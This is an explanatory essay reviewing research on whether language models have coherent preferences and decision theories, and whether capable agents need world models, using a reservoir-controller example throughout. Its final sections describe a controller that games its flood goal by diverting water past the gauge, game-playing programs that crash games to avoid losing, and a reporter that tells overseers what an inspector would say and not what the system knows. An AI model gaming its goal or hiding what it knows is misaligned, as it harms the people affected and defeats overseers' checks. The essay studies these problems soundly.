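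The researchers tested the fitted utilities on choices they hadn't used for fitting. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Circular preferences, which money pumps exploit, also became rarer, and fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were circular in the largest models.

An expected-utility maximiser needs more than a consistent ranking of events, so the researchers also asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The fitted utility of a gamble should equal the expected utility of its prizes. The fitting procedure doesn't force the two numbers to agree, so comparing them tests the models' preferences. More capable models came closer to agreement, including when the question didn't state the probabilities, for instance when it mentioned a party winning an election without naming the candidate.

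Another test used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is a strong tendency, but a strict maximiser would choose it nearly every time.

The researchers also found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. The network therefore contains this information, but the information may not affect the model's choices. To test this, researchers would need to alter that activity and see whether the choices changed to match.

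One result counts against the general trend towards coherence. When the researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum later, the more capable models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely, as people's do. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a sum might be its amount divided by 1 + *t*, where *t* is the delay in years. An agent with this rule prefers £100 now to £150 in a year, which it values at only £75. If both payments are ten years further off, it values them at about £9.10 and £12.50, so it prefers to wait for the £150. Ten years later it will prefer the £100 again, and might pay to switch. An agent that discounts by the same fraction each year never reverses its preference. However, the experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, so it didn't show whether the models would reverse their choices.

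### Order, small improvements and context

Even advanced models sometimes choose by position. When two options were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", regardless of which event each letter stood for. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices. But an even split could also mean that the model hasn't ranked the two options. Slightly improving one of them can help distinguish this from indifference.

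Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used improvements of this kind to test the claim that models have coherent values. They took events from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. A series might run from a town getting a clinic that opens one morning a week to its getting a fully staffed hospital. They discarded series whose order was unclear, which left 100. They then asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same.

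| Model | Chose the better of two versions when comparing them directly | Share of comparisons in which improvement never made the model choose a version less often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | 98.4% | 54.1% |
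| GPT-5.4 nano, with reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| Average of all 16 configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% |

The models almost always recognised the better version, but often failed to carry that judgement over to comparisons with a third event. Time to reason helped every GPT-5.4 model. Size didn't reliably help, since the medium-sized mini was more coherent than the full model. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate large ones may make the small ones more coherent, in which case the effect of size would be hard to isolate.

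This measure is very strict, because each comparison has six steps from one version to the next and a single small fall means failure. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a fall at only about one step in twelve. The broad trend was usually upwards, and a version's position in its series helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. The measure can also be too generous, because a model that did not respond to the improvements at all would pass. The average results for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so some of its high score may reflect a weak response to the improvements.

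The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three events drawn at random from 500 will usually differ a lot in value, and a model can rank them consistently even if its preferences are rough. Neighbouring versions in a series differ much less. The results fit a model with a stable broad ranking and unreliable fine distinctions. Reliability also depends on the subject. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed 100% of the comparisons about life and species but only 47% of those about religion, perhaps because the text models learn from contains more disagreement about religion.

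A model's preferences can also change with its task. *Utility Engineering* found stable preferences across seven languages, various phrasings and long stretches of unrelated software records. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead made the choice part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

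In these experiments, models mostly kept the same broad ranking of 50 events when the task changed, but the rates at which they traded one good for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model valued ten lives in one country the same as one in another, a change of that size would turn the ten into about 25 or 4. The models' rankings of countries also shifted, even on factual matters such as life expectancy. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was the least, so greater capability didn't bring greater stability here.

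One could preserve the utility function by counting the task as part of the outcome, so that saving a life while writing a news article has a different value from saving one while writing a Reddit post. Any behaviour can be described as utility maximisation in this way, but doing so makes the function less useful for prediction. A simpler explanation is that the model gives whatever answer suits the document it is writing. In that case, the utilities fitted to bare questions would describe the model's answers in only one kind of document.

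Similar problems arise when a model estimates a person's preferences. Developers have begun to use language models to convert people's descriptions of what they want into numbers that another program can optimise. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce the average of a model's numerical judgements, and concludes that it cannot. On such a scale, if one hotel is worth $30 more than a second, and the second $20 more than a third, the first must be worth $50 more than the third. A program that relied on inconsistent figures could choose badly, because its inputs would depend on which comparisons the model made.

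### Whether stated preferences affect a model's work

All these experiments collect statements about what a model prefers. People often work harder for outcomes they prefer, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated the earlier method on seven recent models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so the models' preferences looked coherent by the original standard.

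The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations from Chinese, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which did not see the promises, judged which piece of work in each pair was better.

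The judges chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. By contrast, telling a model how important it was to perform well produced better work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the judges chose that work 76.8% of the time.

The models' work improved when they were told to try harder, so they hadn't been doing their best. This weakens one possible defence of the utility interpretation, that a maximiser with no reason to limit its effort would do its best for any outcome it valued at all. It is harder to rule out that the models treated the promise of funding as false. Promises to fund harmful causes did lead to worse work, which suggests that the models took some account of what the sponsor would pay for. But training that discourages models from assisting with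 harm could explain that effect without any calculation of utility.

The result makes it less likely that the fitted utilities represent goals these models pursue generally. It also illustrates the limits of choice experiments, which can establish that a model's stated choices follow a regular pattern but can't identify the mechanism behind it. A network could produce the same ranking in the survey by calculating the value of each outcome, by reproducing preferences common in its training text, or by giving the kinds of answer that human raters rewarded. These mechanisms might lead to very different behaviour when the model was running a business.

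### Newcomb-like problems

Expected utility doesn't by itself determine what to do when someone can predict or copy the agent, so other researchers have tested which decision theory models favour. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote two kinds of question about Newcomb-like problems. One kind tests whether the model understands what a particular theory recommends, and the other asks what the model itself would do. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026), Oesterheld's group was the first to find that more capable models lean towards evidential decision theory, and Anthropic found the same trend when it tested Claude Opus 4.7.

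In a later online analysis, the group reported that understanding of decision theory correlated with rejection of CDT at 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's models and about 0.8 among all models. One possible explanation was that all models share a bias against CDT and the more capable ones are better at working out which answer fits it. The researchers checked this by controlling for how well each model understood the particular scenario, and found that a model's general capability still helped to predict its answer.

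Convergence of intelligent systems on one decision theory is only one possible explanation for these results. People discussing them suggested that the models had learned from online forums where CDT is unpopular, that companies had trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, or that training several models together had encouraged cooperation. The Kimi experiment described earlier shows that training can also push a model towards CDT. Another participant reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Some of these answers may therefore reflect deference to experts.

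A high score for evidential reasoning also doesn't show which alternative to CDT a model follows, because evidential and functional decision theory agree on most of the questions. They differ in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone when it sees the money. An ordinary evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about what the second box contains. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes only the second box when it sees the million, so the predictor puts the money there.

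Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 departed at least partly from the evidential answer. She set aside those that also tested something else. One, for example, asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new system will follow causal decision theory. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a model could give it without favouring that theory. Cooper thought that evidential and functional decision theory agreed on 13 of the remaining 17 questions, so most of Opus's departures cannot be explained by its following functional decision theory instead. Opus seems to have a strong leaning but not to apply any single theory throughout.

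Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models behave in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than their opinions about decision theories. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. To see why the similarity score might matter, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a model treats the score as the probability that both players will make the same choice, its expected payoffs are as follows.

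| Probability of the same choice | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should start to cooperate at about 71%, while a causal reasoner should defect at every level because it treats the other player's choice as fixed.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as CDT recommends. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores, which none of the standard theories would explain. Each cooperation rate comes from only ten samples, so the rates are rough.

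Many models wrote out expected-value calculations before choosing. Their results depended on what they assumed an opponent who didn't match them would do, which was usually to defect. Under that assumption, with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth three times the similarity score and defecting is always worth 1, so the model should switch at 33% instead of 71%. Two models could therefore use the same formula and the same score but make opposite choices.

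The models also responded to information that should have made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same comparison as differences rather than similarities. An expected-utility maximiser would respond to what the score implies about the other player, however it was worded.

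In every setting, every model treated its own payoff as an important consideration in its written reasoning. So these models contain decision theory in a limited sense, since they have learned to apply it to problems with numbers, much as an economics student does. They may not use it for other decisions, just as that student may choose a career without calculating anything. The written reasoning may also leave out much of what the network computes.

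### Whether more capable systems will need to plan

People who expect advanced AI to have a decision-theoretic core can reply that present models still lack something. One participant in an online debate about brain-like AI argued that a good model of the world cannot do much on its own. To start a company and run it for years, a system must also choose what to attempt, act without waiting for instructions, and keep learning from the results. He thought this required reinforcement learning, but not that the method had to be sophisticated or was the secret of human intelligence.

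His opponent answered that intelligence comes mostly from perception and abstraction. Existing programs plan better than people in closed games such as Go, but people are much better at finding useful concepts in a confusing world. If a car could reliably predict the traffic around it for the next 30 seconds, fairly simple planning methods would be enough to drive it. The two were partly disagreeing about words, because the first counted some of these simple methods as reinforcement learning. They agreed that something has to select actions. A system could therefore need an approximation of expected utility and still owe most of its intelligence to the part that makes the predictions.

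Another argument for coherence is based on human psychology. People try to make consistent decisions, for example by settling on a career instead of changing their minds every week, and other complex minds might do the same. A critic replied that people find this difficult, so it may be a cultural technique rather than a basic feature of intelligence. He also objected that the case for coherent AI depends on a long chain of claims. If ten independent claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 35%.

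Ajayi and colleagues' results give some evidence that coherence comes from later training rather than from predicting text. They tested two versions of GLM-4.5, an openly available language model. The version trained only to predict text passed 10.1% of the comparisons between improved events and unrelated ones. The version with further training passed 79.5%, even without time to reason. Part of this gap may come from how preferences were measured, because the researchers read the first version's preferences directly from its word probabilities, which can reveal tiny falls that 20 separate answers would hide. The first version showed a clear upward trend overall, so text prediction alone seems to have given it a rough ordering of better and worse.

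## Why a system held to its creators' model keeps that model's errors

If the reservoir program's creators leave the true flood probability, 0.2, out of the values the program can consider, the program is misspecified and may keep making the wrong decision no matter how many floods it records.

### Learning without the true hypothesis

Suppose the program can consider only three values for the probability of a flood: 0.05, 0.1 and 0.35. If it is a Bayesian learner, it reweights them after every season the way AIXI does. In the long run, nearly all the weight goes to whichever value best predicts the whole record, even if it is wrong.

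Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the learner's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, these are the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If P is the true distribution and Q is a hypothesis, the divergence is

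D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

where *y* runs over everything that could happen. The divergence is zero when Q matches P, and large when Q gives a very low probability to something that happens often. With a true flood probability of 0.2 and natural logarithms, the three hypotheses compare as follows.

| Hypothesis | Divergence from the truth | Act it recommends | Average value of that act |
|---|---|---|---|
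| 0.05 | 0.140 | Hold | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | Hold | −2 |
| 0.35 | 0.054 | Release | 3.2 |

The program settles on 0.1. If it starts with equal weights, then after 1,000 seasons with 200 floods it will assign 0.1 about 18,000 times the probability of 0.35, and more data will only make it more certain. It will hold the water every season. It would have done better to settle on 0.35, which is slightly worse at predicting floods but leads to the right decision. Bayesian learning selects the hypothesis that predicts best, regardless of how the predictions will be used.

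A larger set of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem if it still excludes the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

The learner settles on one hypothesis only if one is closer to the truth than all the others. Berk showed that if several are equally close, its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a learner thinks that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. If the learner starts with even odds, ten more heads than tails makes the odds about 59,000 to 1. In a long series of fair tosses, heads and tails will each lead by this much again and again, so the learner will keep moving from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

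The way a learner updates its beliefs also matters. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) studies a learner that moves only part of the way from its old beliefs to the Bayesian answer, and by a smaller fraction as it gathers more evidence. The paper proves that this learner's predictions approach those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. In the reservoir example, a mixture of 60% of the 0.1 hypothesis and 40% of the 0.35 hypothesis gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.2. The cautious learner would therefore predict floods correctly and release the water, although none of its hypotheses is true. The Bayesian learner becomes too sure of one hypothesis to benefit from the others. However, no mixture of the three hypotheses can exceed 0.35, so even the cautious learner could not predict a higher value correctly.

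### Why real systems are always misspecified

Realizability is the assumption that a learner's starting beliefs give the truth at least some probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent normally can't satisfy this assumption. The agent is part of the world and much smaller than it, so it has no room for an exact model. An accurate model can also be impossible because the world reacts to it. In their example, someone tries to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the construction crew will see the map and build the road somewhere else to prove it wrong.

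A Bayesian learner still has one useful guarantee when it is misspecified, meaning that all its hypotheses are false. Suppose it starts with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. However long the record becomes, the learner will have given it at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the best hypothesis gave it. This limits the learner's total loss from not knowing at the start which hypothesis was best.

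This guarantee covers only predictions, and only relative to the hypotheses in the set. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the learner's probabilities may not match how often events occur, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be poor, and it may be wrong about what causes what. AIXI has this limitation even though it considers every computable environment. It predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the known proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

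### A missing variable

A wrong flood probability would show up in the flood records, but a missing variable may not. Suppose half of all springs are warm, and melting snow gives them a flood probability of 0.2. The other half are cold and never flood. The engineers haven't thought of temperature, so the controller has no variable for it.

| Spring | Probability of a flood | Value of holding | Value of releasing |
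|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.2 | −2 | 3.2 |
| Cold | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 |

The controller correctly learns that one spring in ten brings a flood, so it holds the water every year and averages 4. If the engineers check its forecasts against the total number of floods, they will find no error, because 0.1 is the correct flood rate across all springs, the only rate the controller can represent. They would find the problem only if they checked warm and cold springs separately, which they have no reason to do.

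A second controller has the variable "warm" in its model. It releases the water in warm springs and holds it in cold ones, for an average of (3.2 + 10)/2 = 6.6. Both controllers maximise expected utility, so the whole gain of 2.6 comes from the better model. A better decision rule could not have helped the first controller, because holding the water every year is already the best it can do with the information it has. A model that predicted every flood perfectly would raise the average to 9.

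The second controller could follow the rule quite badly and still do better than the first. If a fault made it do the opposite of what it calculated in one spring out of five, it would average 5.48. It would have to choose wrongly about 46% of the time to do as badly as the first controller. These figures depend on the numbers in the example, but they illustrate why Wang and others think most of intelligence lies in the work that decision theory assumes has already been done.

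### What a robust agent must know

Two theorems support the broader claim that a good model of the world is central to intelligence. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved the one that Levine's survey describes, in which an experimenter works out an agent's model from the points at which it switches between choices. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the surroundings that determine how good the decision is. The reservoir meets this condition, since opening the gates doesn't change the weather.
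- The best decision depends on how likely the various states of the surroundings are.
- The experimenter knows the agent's utility function, can alter any relevant variable, and tells the agent what has changed.
- After every such change, and without retraining, the agent's expected utility is within some amount δ of the best possible.

If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine a complete causal model of everything that influences its utility, except in a few finely balanced cases. If δ is small, the model is approximate. Its errors are roughly proportional to δ, and it may leave out weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model has enough information to choose nearly optimally after any of these changes.

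This theorem implies that a controller without the variable "warm" can't cope with every change in its surroundings. Suppose a changing climate makes 80% of springs warm. The controller with the variable still makes the right choice each spring and averages 4.56. The controller without it keeps holding the water and averages 0.4 until it has seen enough floods to raise its estimate.

The model must be causal because a variable that merely accompanies the cause can stop being useful. Suppose meltwater makes the river cloudy, so cloudy water predicts floods as well as a thermometer does. If a landowner upstream then digs a pond where the silt settles, the river will stay clear even when the snow melts, and a controller that relies only on the link between cloudy water and floods will hold water back during a warm spring. If its model instead includes melting snow as the cause of both the floods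 and the cloudiness, the controller can allow for the pond when an engineer reports it.

### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that faces new goals instead of changes to its surroundings. Its theorem assumes that the agent's actions can affect what happens next. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, completed in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

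Suppose that a certain action leads from one state to another with probability P. Richens and colleagues show that someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can work out P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

They do this by giving the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have to bet on whether a sticking door will open at most *k* times in 100 pushes or more than *k* times. If it bets on "more than *k*" whenever *k* is below 40, and on "at most *k*" otherwise, it acts as if the door opens about 40% of the time.

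The formula shows how accurate an agent's model must be for a given level of ability. With P = 0.4 and no avoidable failures, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can sometimes achieve very long goals. But an agent could be good at a wide range of tasks without knowing about a rare event, such as an unlikely disaster. If P is 0.001 and goals have 101 steps, the permitted error is about 0.0045, which is larger than P, so the theorem allows the agent to treat the event as impossible.

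Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if an observer can infer nothing from its choices about how large any of these probabilities are. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the error fell at about the rate in the formula. These results are encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

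The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at its goals, not that it obeys axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It is therefore a stronger reason to expect a capable system to have a world-model than the exploitation argument is to expect it to have a utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that theorems which derive beliefs and utilities from preferences can assign both to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. However, both world-model theorems judge an agent by how close it comes to the best achievable result, so the standard of success still comes from decision theory.

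Like the earlier theorem, the 2025 one doesn't show that an agent plans with its world-model. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can't. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a capable agent's world-model and use it to make the agent safer. But to run the test, the experimenter must be able to describe the states or alter the variables. Engineers who had never thought of temperature couldn't use this method to discover that a controller's model included it.

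### Errors that people pass on

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, even though they aren't confined to a list of variables their designers chose. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that the models can inherit people's mistakes from that writing. Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

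Silver and Sutton's main example is a thought experiment. An AI trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the spirits in things. One trained 1,000 years ago might have explained them by the will of God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton conclude that an AI that can't do the same will be an "echo chamber" for existing human knowledge, however sophisticated it is.

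Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about training that relies on human ratings. Raters usually judge an answer or a plan before anyone has tried it, so the system can't learn a strategy that the raters undervalue. Suppose the reservoir engineers, who haven't thought of temperature, rate a controller's decisions at the start of each spring. They will mark it down whenever it releases the water, and training will remove the habit of releasing it in warm springs. Training based on the harvest and the flood damage at the end of the year would instead reward that habit. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on such outcomes "grounded", and cite the new strategies that a program discovered in chess and Go as evidence of what a system can learn without human examples.

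They add that any fixed system may become less suited to its surroundings as the world changes. A controller could start with an excellent model of the valley and still be wrong after 30 years of new buildings, new crops and warmer winters. Learning from experience would let it adjust.

The history of physics is good evidence that people's models contain serious errors that nobody has noticed. It is weaker evidence that an AI must leave human thinking behind to correct them. People made each of the advances in Silver and Sutton's example and taught them to others. An AI could likewise run experiments and report the results in terms its creators understand. Inherited errors also vary in importance. An engineer who knows only Newton's mechanics can design a good dam, because quantum mechanics wouldn't change the design. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may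 make AI harder to interpret.

### Whether a new model would be better

A system free to leave its creators' model may replace it with a worse one. Suppose the controller has records of 20 springs, two of which brought floods, and tests 30 irrelevant facts, such as whether the first storm fell on an even date. If each fact is true of about half the springs, then about 15 of the 30 will, by chance, be true of both flood springs or of neither. The controller might decide that springs with an even-dated first storm have a flood probability of 0.2 and that the others are safe. It would then release the water half the time for no good reason and average 3.8, slightly less than if it had never looked for a new variable. If its creators' model had included temperature and the controller had replaced temperature with the date, its average would have fallen from 6.6 to 3.8.

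More data would expose the false pattern about dates, but some errors prevent a system from collecting the data that would correct them. Berk's theorem covers what *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls exogenous learning, in which the learner's actions don't affect its observations. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) extends the theory to agents that act as well as learn, and notes that an agent may reasonably keep a false belief if testing it would require a large sacrifice. For example, a controller might know that floods have a probability of 0.2 but wrongly believe that opening the gates in spring usually breaks them. If it therefore values releasing the water at −3 and holding it at −2, it will always hold the water and never find out that the gates are sound.

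Economists have also studied agents that can switch from one model to another. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) defines a model as persistent against a competitor if an agent who starts with it has a positive probability of eventually settling on it for good, perhaps after switching back and forth many times. The paper proves that some false models can persist against every possible competitor, including the true model. Being free to change models therefore allows an agent to improve but doesn't guarantee that it will.

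Richens and Everitt's work points to a similar obstacle. An agent can't learn a causal model from data that fit several equally well. If records show warm springs and cloudy water together, even a more flexible learner couldn't tell from them which causes the other. It would need suitable experiments, or reliable assumptions from people who already understood the river. A new model can also make the system's goals hard to apply if its creators defined them in terms of the old model.

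### Allowing for known errors

Those who prefer a confined system can also argue that its errors are manageable, because engineers constantly use models they know to be wrong. In the reservoir example, if the true probability of a flood is *p*, mistakenly holding the water loses 56*p* − 6 compared with releasing it, so each percentage point of *p* above the threshold of 0.107 adds only 0.56 to the loss. This agrees with Richens and Everitt's result that small errors in a causal model need cause only small losses.

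Engineers can also add a safety margin. Suppose the controller estimates the probability of a flood at 0.1, but its creators suspect it is 0.2. They could tell the controller to release the water every year. This would lose 0.4 a season if the estimate is right and gain 5.2 if their suspicion is right. It is worthwhile if they think there is more than about a 7% chance that the probability is 0.2.

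A margin is much less useful when the model is missing a variable. Releasing the water every year averages 3.6 when half the springs are warm, far below the 6.6 that a better model would achieve. The engineers could get 6.6 from the old controller by overriding it in warm springs, but only if they knew that temperature mattered, and then they could add it to the model.

They may still notice that something is missing before they know what it is. Suppose that warm springs come in runs of ten years. If the chance of a flood were 10% every spring, the chance of four or more floods in a particular decade would be only 1.3%. In a warm decade, it is about 12%. A cluster like this would be a reason to suspect the model and look for a cause. But this check works only because warm springs come together, and if they were scattered at random, the dates of the floods would contain no such clue.

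A confined system could still take temperature into account, however. Like the program that discovered snow depth, a controller could propose "warm" as a new variable, wait for the engineers to test it, and still count as confined. The reservoir example is therefore a strong argument for letting a system add to its creators' model. Letting it go beyond what they can understand would require a different justification, an example in which people could not inspect the better variable and using it was worth more than being able to check it.

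## The case against letting a system outgrow its creators' understanding

Adding temperature to the reservoir controller's model raised the controller's average from 4 to 6.6, but the calculation assumed that the controller would keep pursuing what its engineers wanted. Opponents of letting a system outgrow its creators' understanding doubt this. They argue that a system's goals may stop making sense when its model changes, and that overseers may be unable to find out what the system knows. They also think it is unwise to give a machine questions its makers have no idea how to answer.

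### When a goal no longer fits the model

Suppose the engineers defined a flood as any spring in which the gauge below the dam reads more than three metres. As long as the controller's model contains only rainfall, river level and the gates, it can't tell a high reading from a flooded town. A more detailed model of the valley would include the gauge as an object, as well as a side channel that leaves the river above the gauge and rejoins it just before the town.

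The controller now has a third option. It can keep the reservoir full and send any floodwater through the channel, at a cost of 1. The gauge will never show a flood, so by the written goal this is worth 10 − 1 = 9 in any weather. But in a warm spring the town still has a 20% chance of flooding, so the true value is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 50 = −2.8.

| Act | Score by the gauge in a warm spring | True value in a warm spring | True value in a cold spring |
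|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| Release | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Divert past the gauge | 9 | −2.8 | 9 |

The controller will divert the water in warm springs and hold it in cold ones. It averages 9.5 by its own score, but that score reflects a goal written for its old model. Its true average is (−2.8 + 10)/2 = 3.6, which is worse than the 4 it achieved before its model included temperature.

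The AI researcher Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model, and the crisis occurs when a new ontology has no single thing that matches a term in the system's goal. Here, "flood" could now mean either a high reading or a flooded town. A more accurate model can't settle which one the controller should prevent, because that depends on why the engineers cared about floods.

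AIXI would have this difficulty from the start, because the programs it uses as hypotheses needn't represent rivers or towns in any recognisable form. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell sketched how people might use an efficient version of AIXI as a tool for answering questions. Yudkowsky replied that one program might model the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. The designers could score the sensor readings, but they would have nothing to attach a word like "flood" to. Another participant thought this was too pessimistic, because designers could read the programs and sample the futures they predict. AIXI favours short programs, which may be hard to follow, but it doesn't select them for being incomprehensible.

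Designers could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal as whatever people have in mind. Cousin_it, who devised the alien extortion case, described an AI told to make as much as possible of the substance that a certain thought most likely refers to. Suppose people mean hydrogen, but another substance costs a tenth as much to make. The AI could create many new minds that have the same thought about the cheaper substance, until the thought most likely refers to that substance. Someone suggested counting only thoughts from before the AI received its instructions, since it can't change the past. Cousin_it doubted that anyone knew how to express this restriction mathematically.

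A system can also exploit a badly worded goal without much change in its model of the world. Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) describes programs that were learning to play video games and lost points when their characters died. Some found complicated sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they would have lost. Their designers had not considered a crash. Confining the programs to a game limited the damage but didn't stop them from exploiting the goal. *AIs as Modern Genies*, from Schneier on Security, points out that folk tales contain the same idea. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it floods the house.

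Language models weaken part of this argument, because they can explain that people who want to prevent floods care about houses rather than gauges. Yudkowsky responds, in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, by distinguishing what an AI understands from what it values. The controller could know exactly what its engineers meant and still pursue the gauge reading instead, much as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and look for a way around it.

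People's goals usually survive such changes. A farmer who learns that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen still wants his fields watered. The gauge example is also easy to fix if the controller stops and asks when a term in its goal splits in two. The engineers would redefine a flood as water in the streets, and the controller would go back to averaging 6.6. But this works only if the controller detects the split and the engineers understand the question. It would be much harder if the new model divided the world into categories the engineers had no words for.

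The engineers might also notice that the results are too good. Even a controller that predicted every flood would average only 9, so a long-run average of 9.5 should make them suspicious. Ten years of results wouldn't be enough, because if floods are independent from one spring to the next, a controller that always holds the water has a 35% chance of going that long without a flood and scoring 10 every year. The first flood in the town would probably alert them sooner, but only after the harm was done.

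### Knowledge that overseers cannot elicit

Water seeping under a dam is harder to see than a flood in the streets. Suppose the controller is a neural network that takes readings from hundreds of instruments, and one of its internal quantities has come to track this seepage. The engineers want to know what the network has detected, but they can't read it directly from the network's internals. Paul Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

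The engineers might train a second program, a reporter, to read the network's internal activity and answer the question "Is the dam sound?" They could train it on 1,000 cases in which they had inspected a dam. Training could produce a reporter that reports what the network has detected, or one that predicts what an engineer would say after an inspection. If all 1,000 inspections were correct, both reporters would get every answer right. They would differ only when there was seepage that an inspection would miss, which is when the engineers most need the reporter.

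The engineers could improve the training data by excavating under some of the dams and including cases in which the original inspection was wrong. A reporter that imitates inspectors would get those cases wrong, and training would correct it. But it might then learn to predict what an excavation would find, which is useful but would still mislead the engineers wherever an excavation would miss something. Each improvement therefore limits the problem to what the best available investigation can't detect. That may be good enough for dams, but it is less reassuring when a system reaches conclusions that nobody can investigate.

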